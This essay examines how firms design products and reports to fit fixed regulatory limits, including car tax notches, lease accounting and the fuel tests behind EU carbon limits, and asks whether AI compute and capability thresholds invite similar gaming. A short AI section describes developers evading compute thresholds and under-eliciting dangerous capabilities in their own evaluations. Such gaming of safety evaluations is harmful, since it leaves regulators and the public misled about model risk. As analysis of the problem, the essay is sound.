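# How firms design products to fit fixed regulatory limits, and whether AI thresholds invite the same

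## Fixed limits, proxies and the ways firms respond to them

Many regulations depend on a single number. Owners of cars above a certain engine size pay more tax, airline pilots above a certain age may no longer fly passengers, and companies that train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing must notify the authorities. Each of these numbers is a threshold, a fixed value of some measure at which duties begin or end. A legislature may impose those duties, or a firm may take them on itself. Lawyers call a precise test, usually numeric, a bright-line rule if it leaves no room for judgement.

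Firms can gain or lose a lot of money depending on which side of a fixed limit a product falls, so they have a reason to land on the favourable side. They can often do so without reducing the harm that led the regulator to act. Economists, engineers and accountants have studied this behaviour for decades, mostly in cars and corporate finance. Governments and AI developers have more recently set fixed limits for AI, and it is not yet clear whether firms will respond to them in the same way.

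### Why regulators choose numbers

The American rule that grounded airline pilots at 60 shows what regulators gain and lose by using a fixed number. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, starts from the policymaker's underlying goal, which is for a pilot to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Regulators can't observe this directly, so Diver compares several ways of turning it into a rule. The simplest bars pilots from flying once they turn 60. A vaguer version bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", and a very long one consists of tables that combine hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and many other variables.

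Everyone understands the birthday rule the same way, and anyone can apply it, but it has poor congruence, Diver's term for the fit between a rule and its purpose. An age limit grounds many pilots who should still be flying and may leave some in the cockpit who should not be. Exceptions do not solve the problem, because an exemption for the "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague, while an exemption for anyone who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

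Regulators accept the poor fit for practical reasons. Checking a date of birth takes almost no effort, pilots and airlines know years ahead when the limit will apply, and there is little for lawyers to dispute. A federal appeals court upheld the age-60 rule in 1960, and the Supreme Court has declined to require, as a general matter, that agencies offer waivers from such rules. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing, since officials give a rule its content before people act and give a standard (such as "drive at a reasonable speed") its content only afterwards. Deciding in advance makes most sense when the same question will come up thousands of times, as it does with cars. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, a study of how carmakers respond to fuel-economy taxes and rebates, also note that buyers may notice a stepped schedule more readily than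 a smooth one, and that officials find a stepped schedule easier to run.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The pilot rule measures age in place of the risk of an accident. Age is a proxy for that risk, and some proxies are much cruder. In the early 1940s, British motorists paid car tax according to a "horsepower" figure that, as the newspaper report *Motor Car Tax* explained, took account only of the width of the engine's cylinders. A designer could therefore enlarge an engine without adding to the tax by making the cylinders longer. The report described the formula as a handicap to British carmakers, especially in export markets. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Anderson, had just announced that the tax would instead be based on the engine's full capacity.

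A pilot cannot change his date of birth, so the age rule's errors stay much the same from year to year. But an engine designer can change the width of a cylinder, so the fit between that proxy and the harm depends on how people react to the rule. A measure that worked well when people ignored it may stop working once money depends on it.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In *Goodhart's law* (2025), an entry for an encyclopedia of central banking, he traces it to the early 1970s, when central banks began to set money supply targets to control inflation. Goodhart recalls that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that the central banks had picked. At a conference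 in Sydney that year, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This is rather thin support for something called a law. Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation, and the same years brought an oil shock and a property boom and bust. The British evidence is suggestive but mixed. The Thatcher government set targets for the broad money supply. *The 1981 Budget*, a historical chapter on its economic policy, reports that the link between broad money and inflation did not survive the 1970s, while the link between narrow money and national income did, which fits the law. But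 *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) reports that the Bank of England's equations for the demand for money were already "spectacularly wrong" in 1972, a year after the Bank had set out to replace direct controls on lending with market mechanisms. A change in how banks operated could have upset the equations without any target.

Around 1970, British officials hoped to restrain lending by requiring banks to hold a minimum proportion of liquid assets, which can quickly be turned into cash. Goodhart (2014) points out in *Competition and Credit Control*, a memoir of the period, that commercial bills, a form of short-term company debt, counted towards the requirement. A bank that ran short could adjust its interest rates so that customers borrowed by issuing bills instead of taking ordinary loans. This would restore the bank's ratio without reducing how much its customers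 owed.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate the reaction of the regulated from other ways in which a proxy can fail. Some failures need no reaction at all. Any imperfect measure contains error, so whoever selects the cases with the highest scores also selects the cases with the most flattering errors. For the rest they use a simple model. A regulator has a true goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M, and so permits everything for which M is at least some value c. If the regulator also rewards a high M, a firm's aims become whatever they were before plus M. The firm then looks for some cause of M that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be constant, and changes that. With a threshold there is a further consequence: the reward stops at c, and unless customers care about the difference, a firm gains nothing by going beyond it. (How much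 a firm will spend to reach c is a calculation that economists have worked out in detail.)

### Four responses to a threshold

The best outcome for the regulator is real improvement well past the limit. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal charge on cars with poor fuel economy, applies only below 22.5 miles per gallon. A carmaker that replaced a taxed model with one that gets 35 would legally avoid the tax and save its customers a lot of fuel.

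Designing to the line means making a real change to a product, but only enough to land on the favourable side of the threshold. British cars with engines of 1,399 cubic centimetres (cc) are a familiar example. Employees who received free fuel for private trips in a company car paid income tax on a notional sum. Under HM Treasury's *The Income Tax (Cash Equivalents of Car Fuel Benefits) Order 1999* (1999), that sum was £1,210 for a petrol car of up to 1,400 cc and £1,540 for one just above. Auto Express' magazine feature *1400cc club* dates the fashion for 1.4-litre engines to the late 1980s, when the cheapest company cars had to have engines below 1,400 cc. In a footnote, Sallee and Slemrod suggest another possible explanation, the annual tax that every car owner paid. The company-car rules fit better, because although the annual tax also had a size limit by 1999, it was 1,100 cc, as a ministerial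 answer in *Car engines*, from Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows.

An engine can sit just under a limit without having been designed to fit it. In 1985 one of the cut-offs for company cars was 1.8 litres. The MP Roger King told the Commons that the British manufacturer BL already had an engine just below that size when ministers first set the figure (Hansard, 1985). BL had since replaced that engine with one of just under 2 litres, and King wanted the cut-off raised to suit. The minister confirmed that motor manufacturers were among those who had asked for a 2-litre limit.

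Designing a product to just meet a limit is legal, because the product does meet the rule. Firms also do this with rules about categories. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back, an example that Sallee and Slemrod take from earlier work by the economist Arnold Harberger. Companies have also written leases that fell just short of the numerical tests that would have required them to record a debt.

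Gaming a test improves the measured value but leaves the product much as it was, with no matching improvement in normal use. British governments once set targets for waiting times in hospital emergency departments. The Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining Goodhart's Law* claims that patients waited in ambulances outside so that they would not count as having arrived, which shortened the recorded wait but not the actual one. This is an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, so it is not strong evidence. Carmakers can do something similar, because an official emissions or fuel test covers a limited set of speeds, loads and temperatures, and engineers can tune an engine for those. A gap between test and road results does not by itself show that anyone has done this. From 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency multiplied its laboratory results by 0.9 for city driving and 0.78 for highway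 driving before printing them on fuel-economy labels, because drivers consistently reported worse economy than the labels stated. An unrealistic test could produce that shortfall even if manufacturers did nothing to game it. Gaming a test is often legal, but this depends on how the regulator wrote the test, and emissions law forbids some forms of it.

Illegal concealment goes further, because it depends on the regulator or the buyer not knowing the truth. An everyday example is a seller winding back a used car's mileage counter without telling the buyer. In a notorious case, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that ran the full emissions controls only when it detected an official test. The line between gaming and concealment is not always sharp. Tuning an engine for the test and writing code to recognise the test both exploit the difference between test conditions and ordinary driving,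 and it took regulators and courts some effort to distinguish the two.

### Three limits on AI

AI regulators face a harder form of Diver's drafting problem, because nobody can directly measure the harm a new model might do. The proxy that governments and legislatures have used most often is the amount of computation used to train the model. Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal values, and a compute threshold is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in that process, above which duties apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's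 Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need to run about 53,000 of them for a week to reach the European threshold.

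Heim and Koessler defend compute on much the same grounds as Diver's birthday rule. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the processors can check it. They also claim that compute is hard to game, which no one could say of engine size, because a developer who trains with less of it will generally end up with a less capable and so less dangerous model. If they are right, a developer who cut training compute to stay under a threshold would also reduce some of the risk the regulator is trying to control.

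The claim depends on how closely capability tracks training compute, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. They recommend leaving the compute used for those improvements out of the count, whereas a recital to the AI Act would include it. On these figures, a developer could stop the main run below a threshold and recover much of the lost capability afterwards, and the count would barely rise if the regulator followed their advice. They accept that compute is "an imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

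The closer look would rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set the best-known ones in safety policies that they write and revise themselves. Dangerous ability is much closer to the harm than a count of operations is, and Heim and Koessler rate it the better proxy. But it is much harder to measure, and evaluators cannot measure it before the model exists. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the most the model can do. A developer that writes the threshold, runs the test and faces the consequences of crossing the line has an obvious incentive to test half-heartedly.

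The remaining limit, on hardware, is the US Department of Commerce's restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Whether a chip needs a licence depends partly on a cut-off for its computing-speed score. This limit is the closest of the three to the engine-size tax, because officials can calculate a finished chip's score from its specifications and because the American chipmaker Nvidia has already designed chips for the Chinese market that fell below the cut-off at the time.

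A chip redesigned to score lower is a different chip, but a model can pass a dangerous-capability test either because it is safe or because testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the capability, and the score will look the same. The evidence from cars and accounting therefore needs to show when a fixed limit changes the product, when it changes only the measurement, and which of the two would happen with AI.

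## Economic models of a firm near a threshold

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps. Under the schedule in force from 1991, a manufacturer owes $4,500 on every car officially rated at 14.5 to 15.4 miles per gallon (mpg), and $5,400 on every car rated at 13.5 to 14.4. The tax on a car rated at 14.4 is therefore $900 higher than on one rated at 14.5, although the two burn almost the same amount of fuel. Economists call such a point a notch, because a tiny change in the measure brings a large jump in cost or benefit. The simplest model of a firm near a notch uses only arithmetic. Later models allow for firms that misreport which side of the notch they are on, and for buyers who rely on the same number as the regulator.

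### The arithmetic of a notch

Sallee and Slemrod divide the design of a car into two stages. In the first, the manufacturer chooses the engine, the body and the other features that largely determine fuel economy, without knowing exactly what the car will score. In the second, perhaps a few months before production, engineers test prototypes and the manufacturer decides whether to make small changes, such as lighter parts, a low-friction lubricant or a panel under the car that smooths airflow.

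Suppose a prototype scores 14.4, and reaching 14.5 would take $500,000 of engineering and testing and add $200 to the cost of each car, after subtracting anything extra buyers would pay for the better mileage. (Both figures are illustrative.) The manufacturer saves $900 in tax on each car and keeps $700 of it, so it recovers the $500,000 after selling 715 cars.

A smooth tax that rose by the same $900 over a full mile per gallon would charge $90 for each tenth. The manufacturer would then spend $200 a car to save $90, so it would lose money on the change however many cars it sold.

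If $90 is also a fair estimate of the harm that the extra fuel does to other people, the manufacturer's response to the notch is wasteful. With sales of 2,000 cars, it spends $900,000 to avoid $1.8 million in tax, and this spares other people $180,000 of harm. The lost tax is only a transfer from the government to the firm, so the other $720,000 of spending is a net loss to society.

Cars that start further from the threshold are less likely to cross it. The calculation below assumes that each additional tenth adds another $200 a car and that the engineering cost stays the same.

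| Prototype's rating | Extra cost per car | Tax saving left per car | Sales needed to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | $200 | $700 | 715 |
| 14.3 | $400 | $500 | 1,000 |
| 14.2 | $600 | $300 | 1,667 |
| 14.1 | $800 | $100 | 5,000 |
| 14.0 | $1,000 | none | never |

This gives several predictions that can be checked against a list of real cars. More cars should sit just on the favourable side of a threshold than a smooth distribution would contain, and too few should sit just short of it. This bunching should be stronger among models that sell well, because they spread the engineering cost over more cars, and weaker among exotic sports cars that sell in the dozens. Some cars should overshoot slightly, since a new part may add two tenths when the manufacturer needed only one. Light trucks, which are exempt from the tax, should show no bunching at the same ratings.

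### The case against notches and the case for them

Sallee and Slemrod also estimated how much waste the actual tax causes. They assumed that its average rate, about $800 per mpg, equals the harm that poor fuel economy does to others. A smooth tax at that rate would save every manufacturer $80 for each tenth of an mpg it added. Under the stepped tax, a manufacturer saves nothing from an improvement that crosses no step, even a very cheap one. A manufacturer whose car is a tenth of an mpg short of a step saves $800 by adding that tenth, a rate of $8,000 per mpg.

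They summarise the effect on society in a short formula:

Net gain = (e − τ/2) × ΔX

Here e is the harm avoided per mpg, τ (tau) is the average reward per mpg among the manufacturers that responded, and ΔX is the total improvement across all their cars. The reward is halved because manufacturers make changes costing anywhere from almost nothing up to the full reward, so the average change costs about half of it. Sallee and Slemrod put τ at $4,766. With e at $800, each mile per gallon gained this way cost society $1,583 more than it was worth. Averaged over all the cars in the taxed range, the loss was $10.50 a car, whereas a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70.

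These amounts are tiny next to the price of a car. They cover only the late adjustments, not any first-stage choice of a smaller engine because of the tax. They also depend on Congress having set the tax at the right level. By the same formula, the late adjustments would have been worth making on balance if the true harm were more than about $2,400 per mpg.

Most economists dislike notches, and Sallee and Slemrod name only one paper that defends them, by Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen in 1985. Blinder and Rosen considered a government that wants people to consume more of something socially useful. An ordinary subsidy pays for every unit, including those people would have bought anyway. If a city pays residents $1 for each visit to the public swimming pool, someone who already goes 40 times a year collects $40 without making any extra visits. If the city instead creates a notch by paying $20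 to anyone who goes 50 times, she collects nothing until she has made ten more visits. But someone who already goes 60 times gets $20 for changing nothing, so the result depends on how many residents are in each position. In Blinder and Rosen's simulations, a single notch could produce more extra consumption for the money than a proportional subsidy if people's tastes differed and the government couldn't use a more finely graded schedule.

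This defence applies to notches that officials deliberately place where they will move the most people for the least money. Sallee and Slemrod suspect that most real notches instead began as rough approximations to a smooth schedule, and the defence does not work for those.

The more familiar argument for steps is that they are simple to run and easy to notice. Simplicity matters little for the Gas Guzzler Tax, because the Internal Revenue Service already receives each taxed car's rating to a tenth of a mile per gallon, and multiplying that by a rate is hardly more work than looking it up in a table of eleven charges. Visibility may matter more. A car below 22.5 mpg is officially a gas guzzler, and Sallee and Slemrod suggest that manufacturers may want to avoid the stigma as well as the tax. If so, the top notch could influence the choice of engine in the first stage, while a smooth tax that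 nobody noticed might not. They did not try to measure this benefit, but their estimates imply that, to justify the steps, simplicity and visibility together would need to be worth about $13 a car, the difference between the $10.50 loss and the $2.70 gain.

### Shadow standards

The carmaker in these examples really does raise its car's rating, but firms that report on themselves can also claim to be on the favourable side of a threshold without having reached it. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, modelled accounting reports that can take only two forms. An official standard sets out what firms must show to receive the form they prefer, but they can manipulate the classification. As Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021) describe the set-up in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, an entrepreneur who needs outside money reports to investors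 on how profitable a project is likely to be.

In a hypothetical case, the official standard allows a favourable report only if the project has at least a 70 per cent chance of success. A favourable report is worth $3 million to the entrepreneur, and the expected penalty for a false one is $200,000 for each percentage point by which the project falls short. If she knows that the true chance is 65 per cent, she files the favourable report, because the $3 million gain exceeds the $1 million expected penalty. The two are equal at 55 per cent. Dye calls this break-even point the shadow standard, the one that firms actually apply. As Schantl and Wagenhofer summarise his result, the official standard is always stricter than the shadow standard as long as the cost of breaking it is finite.

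Investors may anticipate the shadow standard, as they do in a related model in Laux and Stocken (2013), *Accounting Standards, Regulatory Enforcement, and Investment Decisions*. In the example above, they would then take a favourable report to mean at least 55 per cent. They still lose something, because they can no longer use the report to tell good projects from mediocre ones, and some of their money goes to projects that should not have received it.

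Standard-setters who wanted the line at 70 per cent but found firms applying 55 would be tempted to raise the official figure to 85, which on these numbers would give 70 in practice. But investors will probably pay more for a favourable report under a stricter standard. That increases the reward for a false report, so the gap between the official figure and the one firms apply widens, and 85 turns out to be too low. Standard-setters who correct only for the last gap they saw could go on raising the figure for some time. Dye calls this drift standards creep and analyses when it will happen. He also compares the standards that sophisticated standard-setters would choose with those chosen by people who know less about how firms report. Schantl and Wagenhofer reach a compatible result in their model, where a regulator who can impose only low penalties does best with a very strict benchmark.

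In Dye's model, a stricter official standard always makes the shadow standard stricter too. Laux and Stocken found that this doesn't always hold when a company's board has to pay a manager to look for new projects. The manager expects to break a stricter standard more often and pay more in penalties, so looking for projects becomes less attractive. The board responds with a larger bonus, which makes a false report more tempting.

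The outcome then depends on what regulators can prove. When a project's quality is hard to verify, they can prove a large shortfall much more easily than a small one. Raising the official standard turns small shortfalls into large ones, so the added deterrence outweighs the larger bonus and the shadow standard rises. When quality is easy to verify, regulators can prove small shortfalls as easily as large ones, so a stricter standard adds no deterrence and the larger bonus lowers the shadow standard. Laux and Stocken conclude that the standard-setter's best option in this second case is to set the official standard low enough that managers have no reason to manipulate.

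### Why no accounting standard can remove the incentive

A firm can avoid the risk of a penalty for breaking an accounting standard by redesigning a transaction until it meets the standard. Accountants call this financial engineering. *Financial Engineering and the Arms Race Between Accounting Standard Setters and Preparers* (Dye, Glover and Sunder, 2015) presents a theorem that standard-setters cannot eliminate all of it, however they write their standards.

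Sunder had set out the reasoning informally a few years earlier, in *Paradox of Writing Clear Rules* (2011). His argument assumes that managers care how the accounts look, that the rules sort many different contracts into a few classes, and that standard-setters decide how a firm must record a contract but not what its terms are.

One test in an American accounting rule of 1976 required a firm to record a lease as a purchase, with the matching debt, if it ran for more than 75 per cent of the asset's life. For an aircraft expected to last 24 years, that limit was 18 years, so an airline could sign a lease for 17 years and 11 months and keep the obligation off its balance sheet, though it would still owe the payments. If the rule-makers lowered the limit to 60 per cent, airlines could shorten their leases again. If they added another test, the airline's advisers could adjust whichever lease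 term it depended on, or invent a new one. Sunder concludes that each clarification of a rule also shows firms more clearly how to avoid it.

Carmakers have a harder time than airlines because they must alter a physical product, while an airline changes only the lease and not the aircraft. Compared with the Gas Guzzler calculation, the fixed cost of having lawyers work out how to draft the lease is much smaller, and the extra cost of each further lease is close to zero, so a single contract may repay the effort. *No Contest* (2019) gives an idea of how much room firms have by comparing ten ways to borrow the same amount of money with the same net economic effect. Under the standards then in force, they had markedly different consequences for the firm's accounts.

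The theorem rules out only a standard that eliminates every attempt at engineering, and a standard that fails to do so may still prevent most of the abuse. Dye and colleagues discuss choosing between standards by how much engineering each would provoke, and they give advice on writing standards that provoke less. The theorem does not support vague wording as a solution, since it holds however the standard is written. Dye and colleagues trace part of the problem to things outside the standards, including managers' incentive pay, limited disclosure, the courts and business culture. The theorem is also about reporting, and a regulator who can test a product in use or forbid its sale has powers that accounting standard-setters lack.

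### When buyers rely on the same number

Both buyers and the regulator receive a car's fuel-economy rating, which complicates the question of who loses when a firm games the test. Reynaert and Sallee (2019) conclude in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* that buyers can be better off.

Their model has one seller, whose product has a quality, such as fuel economy, that nobody outside the firm can observe directly. Buyers and regulators depend on a rating that the seller provides. The seller can raise the rating by improving the product or by gaming it, and both cost money. Buyers detect only some of the gaming.

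Without regulation, buyers make bad choices because they believe the product is cheaper to run than it is, an effect that Reynaert and Sallee call choice distortion. They also pay more, because the seller can charge a higher price for a product that looks better.

When a regulation is binding, gaming it lowers prices instead of raising them. Honest compliance raises the seller's costs, and buyers pay part of the increase through higher prices. Gaming lets the seller avoid some of those costs, so prices fall, much as they would after a tax cut. Buyers still make mistakes, so they gain overall only if they save more from lower prices than they lose from those mistakes.

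Reynaert and Sallee estimated what buyers want and what cars cost to make in the European market, then simulated a rule that forced manufacturers to lower the average fuel consumption rating of the cars they sold. Manufacturers complied by selling more of their efficient models. Buyers were substantially worse off when all manufacturers complied honestly, because the rule pushed them into cars they liked less. They did better when manufacturers could game the ratings instead. Buyers benefited even when the gaming fooled them, because their gain from lower prices was roughly ten times their loss from mistaken choices over a wide range of assumptions.

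Buyers can gain more from lower prices than they lose from false ratings, since every buyer gets the lower price but the rating changes only some buyers' choices. Suppose a false rating hides $300 of fuel costs over a car's life. Someone who would have bought the car anyway would have paid for that fuel anyway, so she loses nothing by the deception, and she benefits if the price is lower. A buyer who switched to the car because of the rating has made a mistake, but it costs her less than $300, because hiding $300 of fuel costs was enough to change her mind. Drivers may still complain, as Americans did about their fuel-economy labels before 1986, because they can see the fuel bill but not the higher price that honest compliance would have brought.

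Reynaert and Sallee measure only the benefit to potential car buyers. They do not count the harm from the carbon dioxide that the ratings conceal, which affects everyone and was the reason for the rule. They are clear that gaming can make society as a whole better off only if the regulation was too strict. Their model also does not determine the eventual size of the environmental damage, because buyers who underestimate fuel costs may buy more cars, while a government that notices the gaming may tighten the limit until it gets the real reductions it wanted.

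The simulations also suggest why gaming might spread. Reynaert and Sallee calculated how much a single manufacturer gains from gaming when its rivals are honest, and found that regulation roughly triples the gain. Even without a rule, the manufacturer profits because its cars look better than they are, but with a rule it also avoids much of the cost of complying. Its rivals still pay that cost, which gives them a stronger reason to start gaming too. The threefold figure depends on estimates for one market, and there is no reason to expect the same multiple elsewhere. The result does imply that the gap between official ratings and actual fuel use should widen across the industry once governments attach money to the rating, and data on real driving can test this.

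## Statistical evidence of products tuned to a limit

Carmakers do not like to say whether they adjust their cars to qualify for a lower tax band, but researchers can often tell from public data. They look for cars bunched just inside the tax limit in official records, or for a growing gap between fuel use in official tests and the fuel that drivers buy. Economists have found both patterns in cars, and have also found American banks bunched just below the sizes at which stricter rules begin.

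### Bunching at the steps of the Gas Guzzler Tax

Since 1991, every step in the Gas Guzzler Tax has come at a fuel-economy rating ending in .5, so the tax is lower on a car rated at 17.5 mpg than on one rated at 17.4. Sallee and Slemrod examined the digit after the decimal point in the ratings of the 1,221 models on the Internal Revenue Service's list of cars taxed from 1991 to 2009. A carmaker that ignored the tax would have no reason to prefer a rating ending in .5 to one ending in .4.

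They found 150 models with ratings ending in .5 and 99 with ratings ending in .4. An even split would be about 125 each, and a fair coin tossed 249 times has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of landing heads 150 or more times. The imbalance remains when the range is widened by a tenth on each side, with 295 models at .5 or .6 and 200 at .3 or .4.

Car models are not independent like coin tosses, because a manufacturer may put the same engine in several models or sell it for several years. Sallee and Slemrod therefore dropped the repeats from a longer dataset, covering 1980 to 2009, and got similar results. To check whether ratings ending in .5 are more common simply because there are more cars at higher mileages, they also fitted a curve through the rest of the distribution and used it to predict how many of the 249 models should have ratings ending in .5. The prediction was 124.8 or 125.4, depending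 on the curve, so the slope of the distribution explains almost none of the difference.

The bunching is stronger among cars that sell well, as expected if each adjustment has a fixed cost. Among models within two tenths of a step, those with ten times the sales were about ten percentage points more likely to be on the favourable side. In the few parts of the range where .4 was at least as common as .5, most of the cars were ultra-luxury models with tiny sales, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars. The link between sales and bunching could also arise because a lower tax reduces the price and so raises sales, but buyers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price for this to explain the difference.

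Sallee and Slemrod found no sign that larger steps attracted more bunching among cars that paid the tax, even though carmakers would be expected to try harder when a step is worth more. The relationship appeared only when they included the top step at 22.5 mpg, where a car escapes the tax altogether.

To rule out engineering or arithmetic as the cause, they looked for the same pattern among vehicles that never paid the tax. Using the unrounded test results that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes for some years, they calculated Gas Guzzler ratings for 5,422 cars that were too efficient to owe anything and 3,236 light trucks that had mileage in the taxed range but were exempt. Neither group's ratings bunched at .5.

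The top step produced the largest response. Sallee and Slemrod estimated from the shape of the distribution that 57 per cent of cars within one mpg of the 22.5 threshold should have been above it, but 82 per cent were. Crossing this step saves $1,000, compared with only $300 or $400 for some others, and also removes the official gas guzzler label.

Carmakers could also avoid the tax by changing the type of vehicle. From about 1985, when the tax began to apply to cars rated at 20 mpg, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg dropped sharply, and the share of light trucks with the same mileage jumped. In separate work, Sallee interpreted this as manufacturers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. Light trucks did not bunch at the tax steps, but the tax probably affected their number.

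### Canada's surprise tax and rebate

In March 2007 the Canadian government announced a scheme that taxed vehicles with high fuel consumption and paid rebates to buyers of economical ones. The rebate started at $1,000 for cars that used 6.5 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres and rose in steps to $2,000 at 5.5 litres. The tax started at $1,000 for cars that used 13 litres and reached $4,000 at 16. Carmakers complained that the scheme had "blindsided" them.

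The surprise makes this a useful experiment because manufacturers had already designed and rated their 2007 models but had until the autumn to change the 2008 versions. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 of the 1,040 vehicles on sale in 2007 with their 2008 successors. Of those 812, 46 changed tax or rebate bracket, and 41 of the 46 moved to a better one.

Cars might have been getting more efficient anyway, so Sallee and Slemrod looked at the 71 models that had been within 0.3 litres of a better bracket in 2007. Fifteen kept the same rating. Of the 56 whose rating changed, 26 landed within 0.2 litres on the good side of the threshold and only 3 within 0.2 litres on the bad side. A general improvement in fuel economy would have left many more models just short of the threshold.

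The models near a threshold were also about twice as likely as the rest to improve by at least 0.3 litres (28 per cent against 14). But models within 0.1 litres of a better bracket were only slightly more likely than others to improve by 0.1 litres, and that difference could easily have been chance, because about 30 per cent of all models improved that much.

### How a carmaker finds a tenth of a mile per gallon

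Half a year is too short to design a new engine, so these changes must have been small. Sallee and Slemrod list lighter parts, low-friction lubricants, panels beneath the car, different tyres, a spoiler, side skirts and a reshaped air dam under the front bumper. Engineers can also recalibrate the engine or gearbox so the car uses a different gear at certain speeds.

A manufacturer could also repeat the test and hope for a better result, but American rules require it to report every valid test and average the results. Or it could build more of a model's lighter versions and fewer of its heavier ones, since they share a single rating, though this is likely to be expensive.

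Former carmaker employees and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told Sallee and Slemrod that carmakers do make late modifications. In 2009, Nissan announced that it would alter some models to qualify for the American "cash for clunkers" scheme, which paid people to trade in old cars for more efficient ones.

Most of these late changes save fuel on the road as well as in the laboratory, but the gearbox changes are more doubtful. Some cars with manual gearboxes have a device that forces the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, and drivers widely believe that manufacturers fit it to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax. Other companies sell kits that they say disable it. A driver who installs one keeps the lower tax but loses any fuel savings from the device.

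Counting decimals can't distinguish these cases. A car that reached 17.5 with lighter parts and a car that reached it with a gear shift its owner later disabled both count as one model on the favourable side. Nor can the count show for certain whether any particular car was tuned to the limit, because about 125 of the 150 models that ended in .5 would have done so by chance. Bunching is therefore good evidence that carmakers as a group respond to the tax, but it can't prove what any one of them intended, and it isn't evidence of anything illegal.

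The fuel saved is small in either case, at most about 0.7 per cent for a car that moves from 14.4 to 14.5 mpg.

Carmakers also respond to thresholds that carry no tax. The label on a new American car shows fuel economy in whole numbers, so a highway result of 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 appears as 30. Sallee and Slemrod found evidence that manufacturers adjust cars to get the higher number on the label.

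### The leeway in the old European fuel test

Researchers cannot look for bunching if a rule has no steps. The European Union's limit on carbon dioxide from new cars, announced in 2007 and adopted in 2009, applied to the average of all the cars a manufacturer sold. Cutting a car's rating by one gram helped the manufacturer by the same amount whatever the car's starting rating, so no particular rating was worth aiming for. Manufacturers still had a strong incentive to lower their averages. None met the standard when the EU announced it, and Reynaert and Sallee report that fines would have averaged €1,250 a car if manufacturers had left their ranges unchanged. France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands added their own incentives by tying car taxes to official carbon dioxide ratings between 2008 and 2010.

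Those ratings came from a laboratory procedure called the New European Driving Cycle, which the EU has since replaced. A professional driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds while equipment collected the exhaust. In a separate "coast-down" test, technicians measured how much the air slowed the car. Carmakers paid the independent facilities that ran the tests, so the facilities had little reason to be strict.

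The rules did not expressly forbid carmakers from submitting a car modified for the test. According to press and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee collected, manufacturers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also calibrate an engine to be especially efficient at the test's speeds and accelerations, which they knew in advance. American law was much more explicit about the condition of the test car and the test procedure.

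Taping the seams of a test car is a pure example of gaming the test, and it should show up as a gap between the car's rated fuel consumption and the amount of fuel drivers buy.

### Fuel receipts from 66 million visits

Reynaert and Sallee measured that difference with data from Travelcard, a Dutch company that supplies fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. Drivers swiped the card and typed in the car's mileage each time they filled up. The records covered 66 million visits to fuel stations between January 2004 and May 2015. Many of the mileages were impossible, and removing the unreliable entries left 24 million visits by about 266,000 drivers.

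Suppose a car's official rating is 4 litres per 100 kilometres, and its driver buys 45 litres after driving 750 kilometres since last refuelling. The car used 6 litres per 100 kilometres, so the gap is 50 per cent of the official rating.

For models released from 1998 to 2006, the average gap between official and actual fuel consumption was 12 to 20 per cent. Official consumption then fell from 6.2 litres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. Actual consumption fell only from about 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models, by which time the gap had reached almost 55 per cent. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 per cent of the apparent gain in fuel economy after the policy began was false.

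The gap in the early years is weak evidence of tuning on its own, because an unrealistic test would also produce a gap and mistakes in the typed mileages tend to inflate it. The increase in the gap is stronger evidence. Reynaert and Sallee compared different versions of the same model and controlled for fuel type, the distance each person drove and the month of each visit, so changes in traffic or in the mix of cars on the road could not account for the increase. The gap still grew by about 41 percentage points between the oldest models and those of 2014, and by about 34 points when they also controlled for the car's age, which was the most demanding of their main checks.

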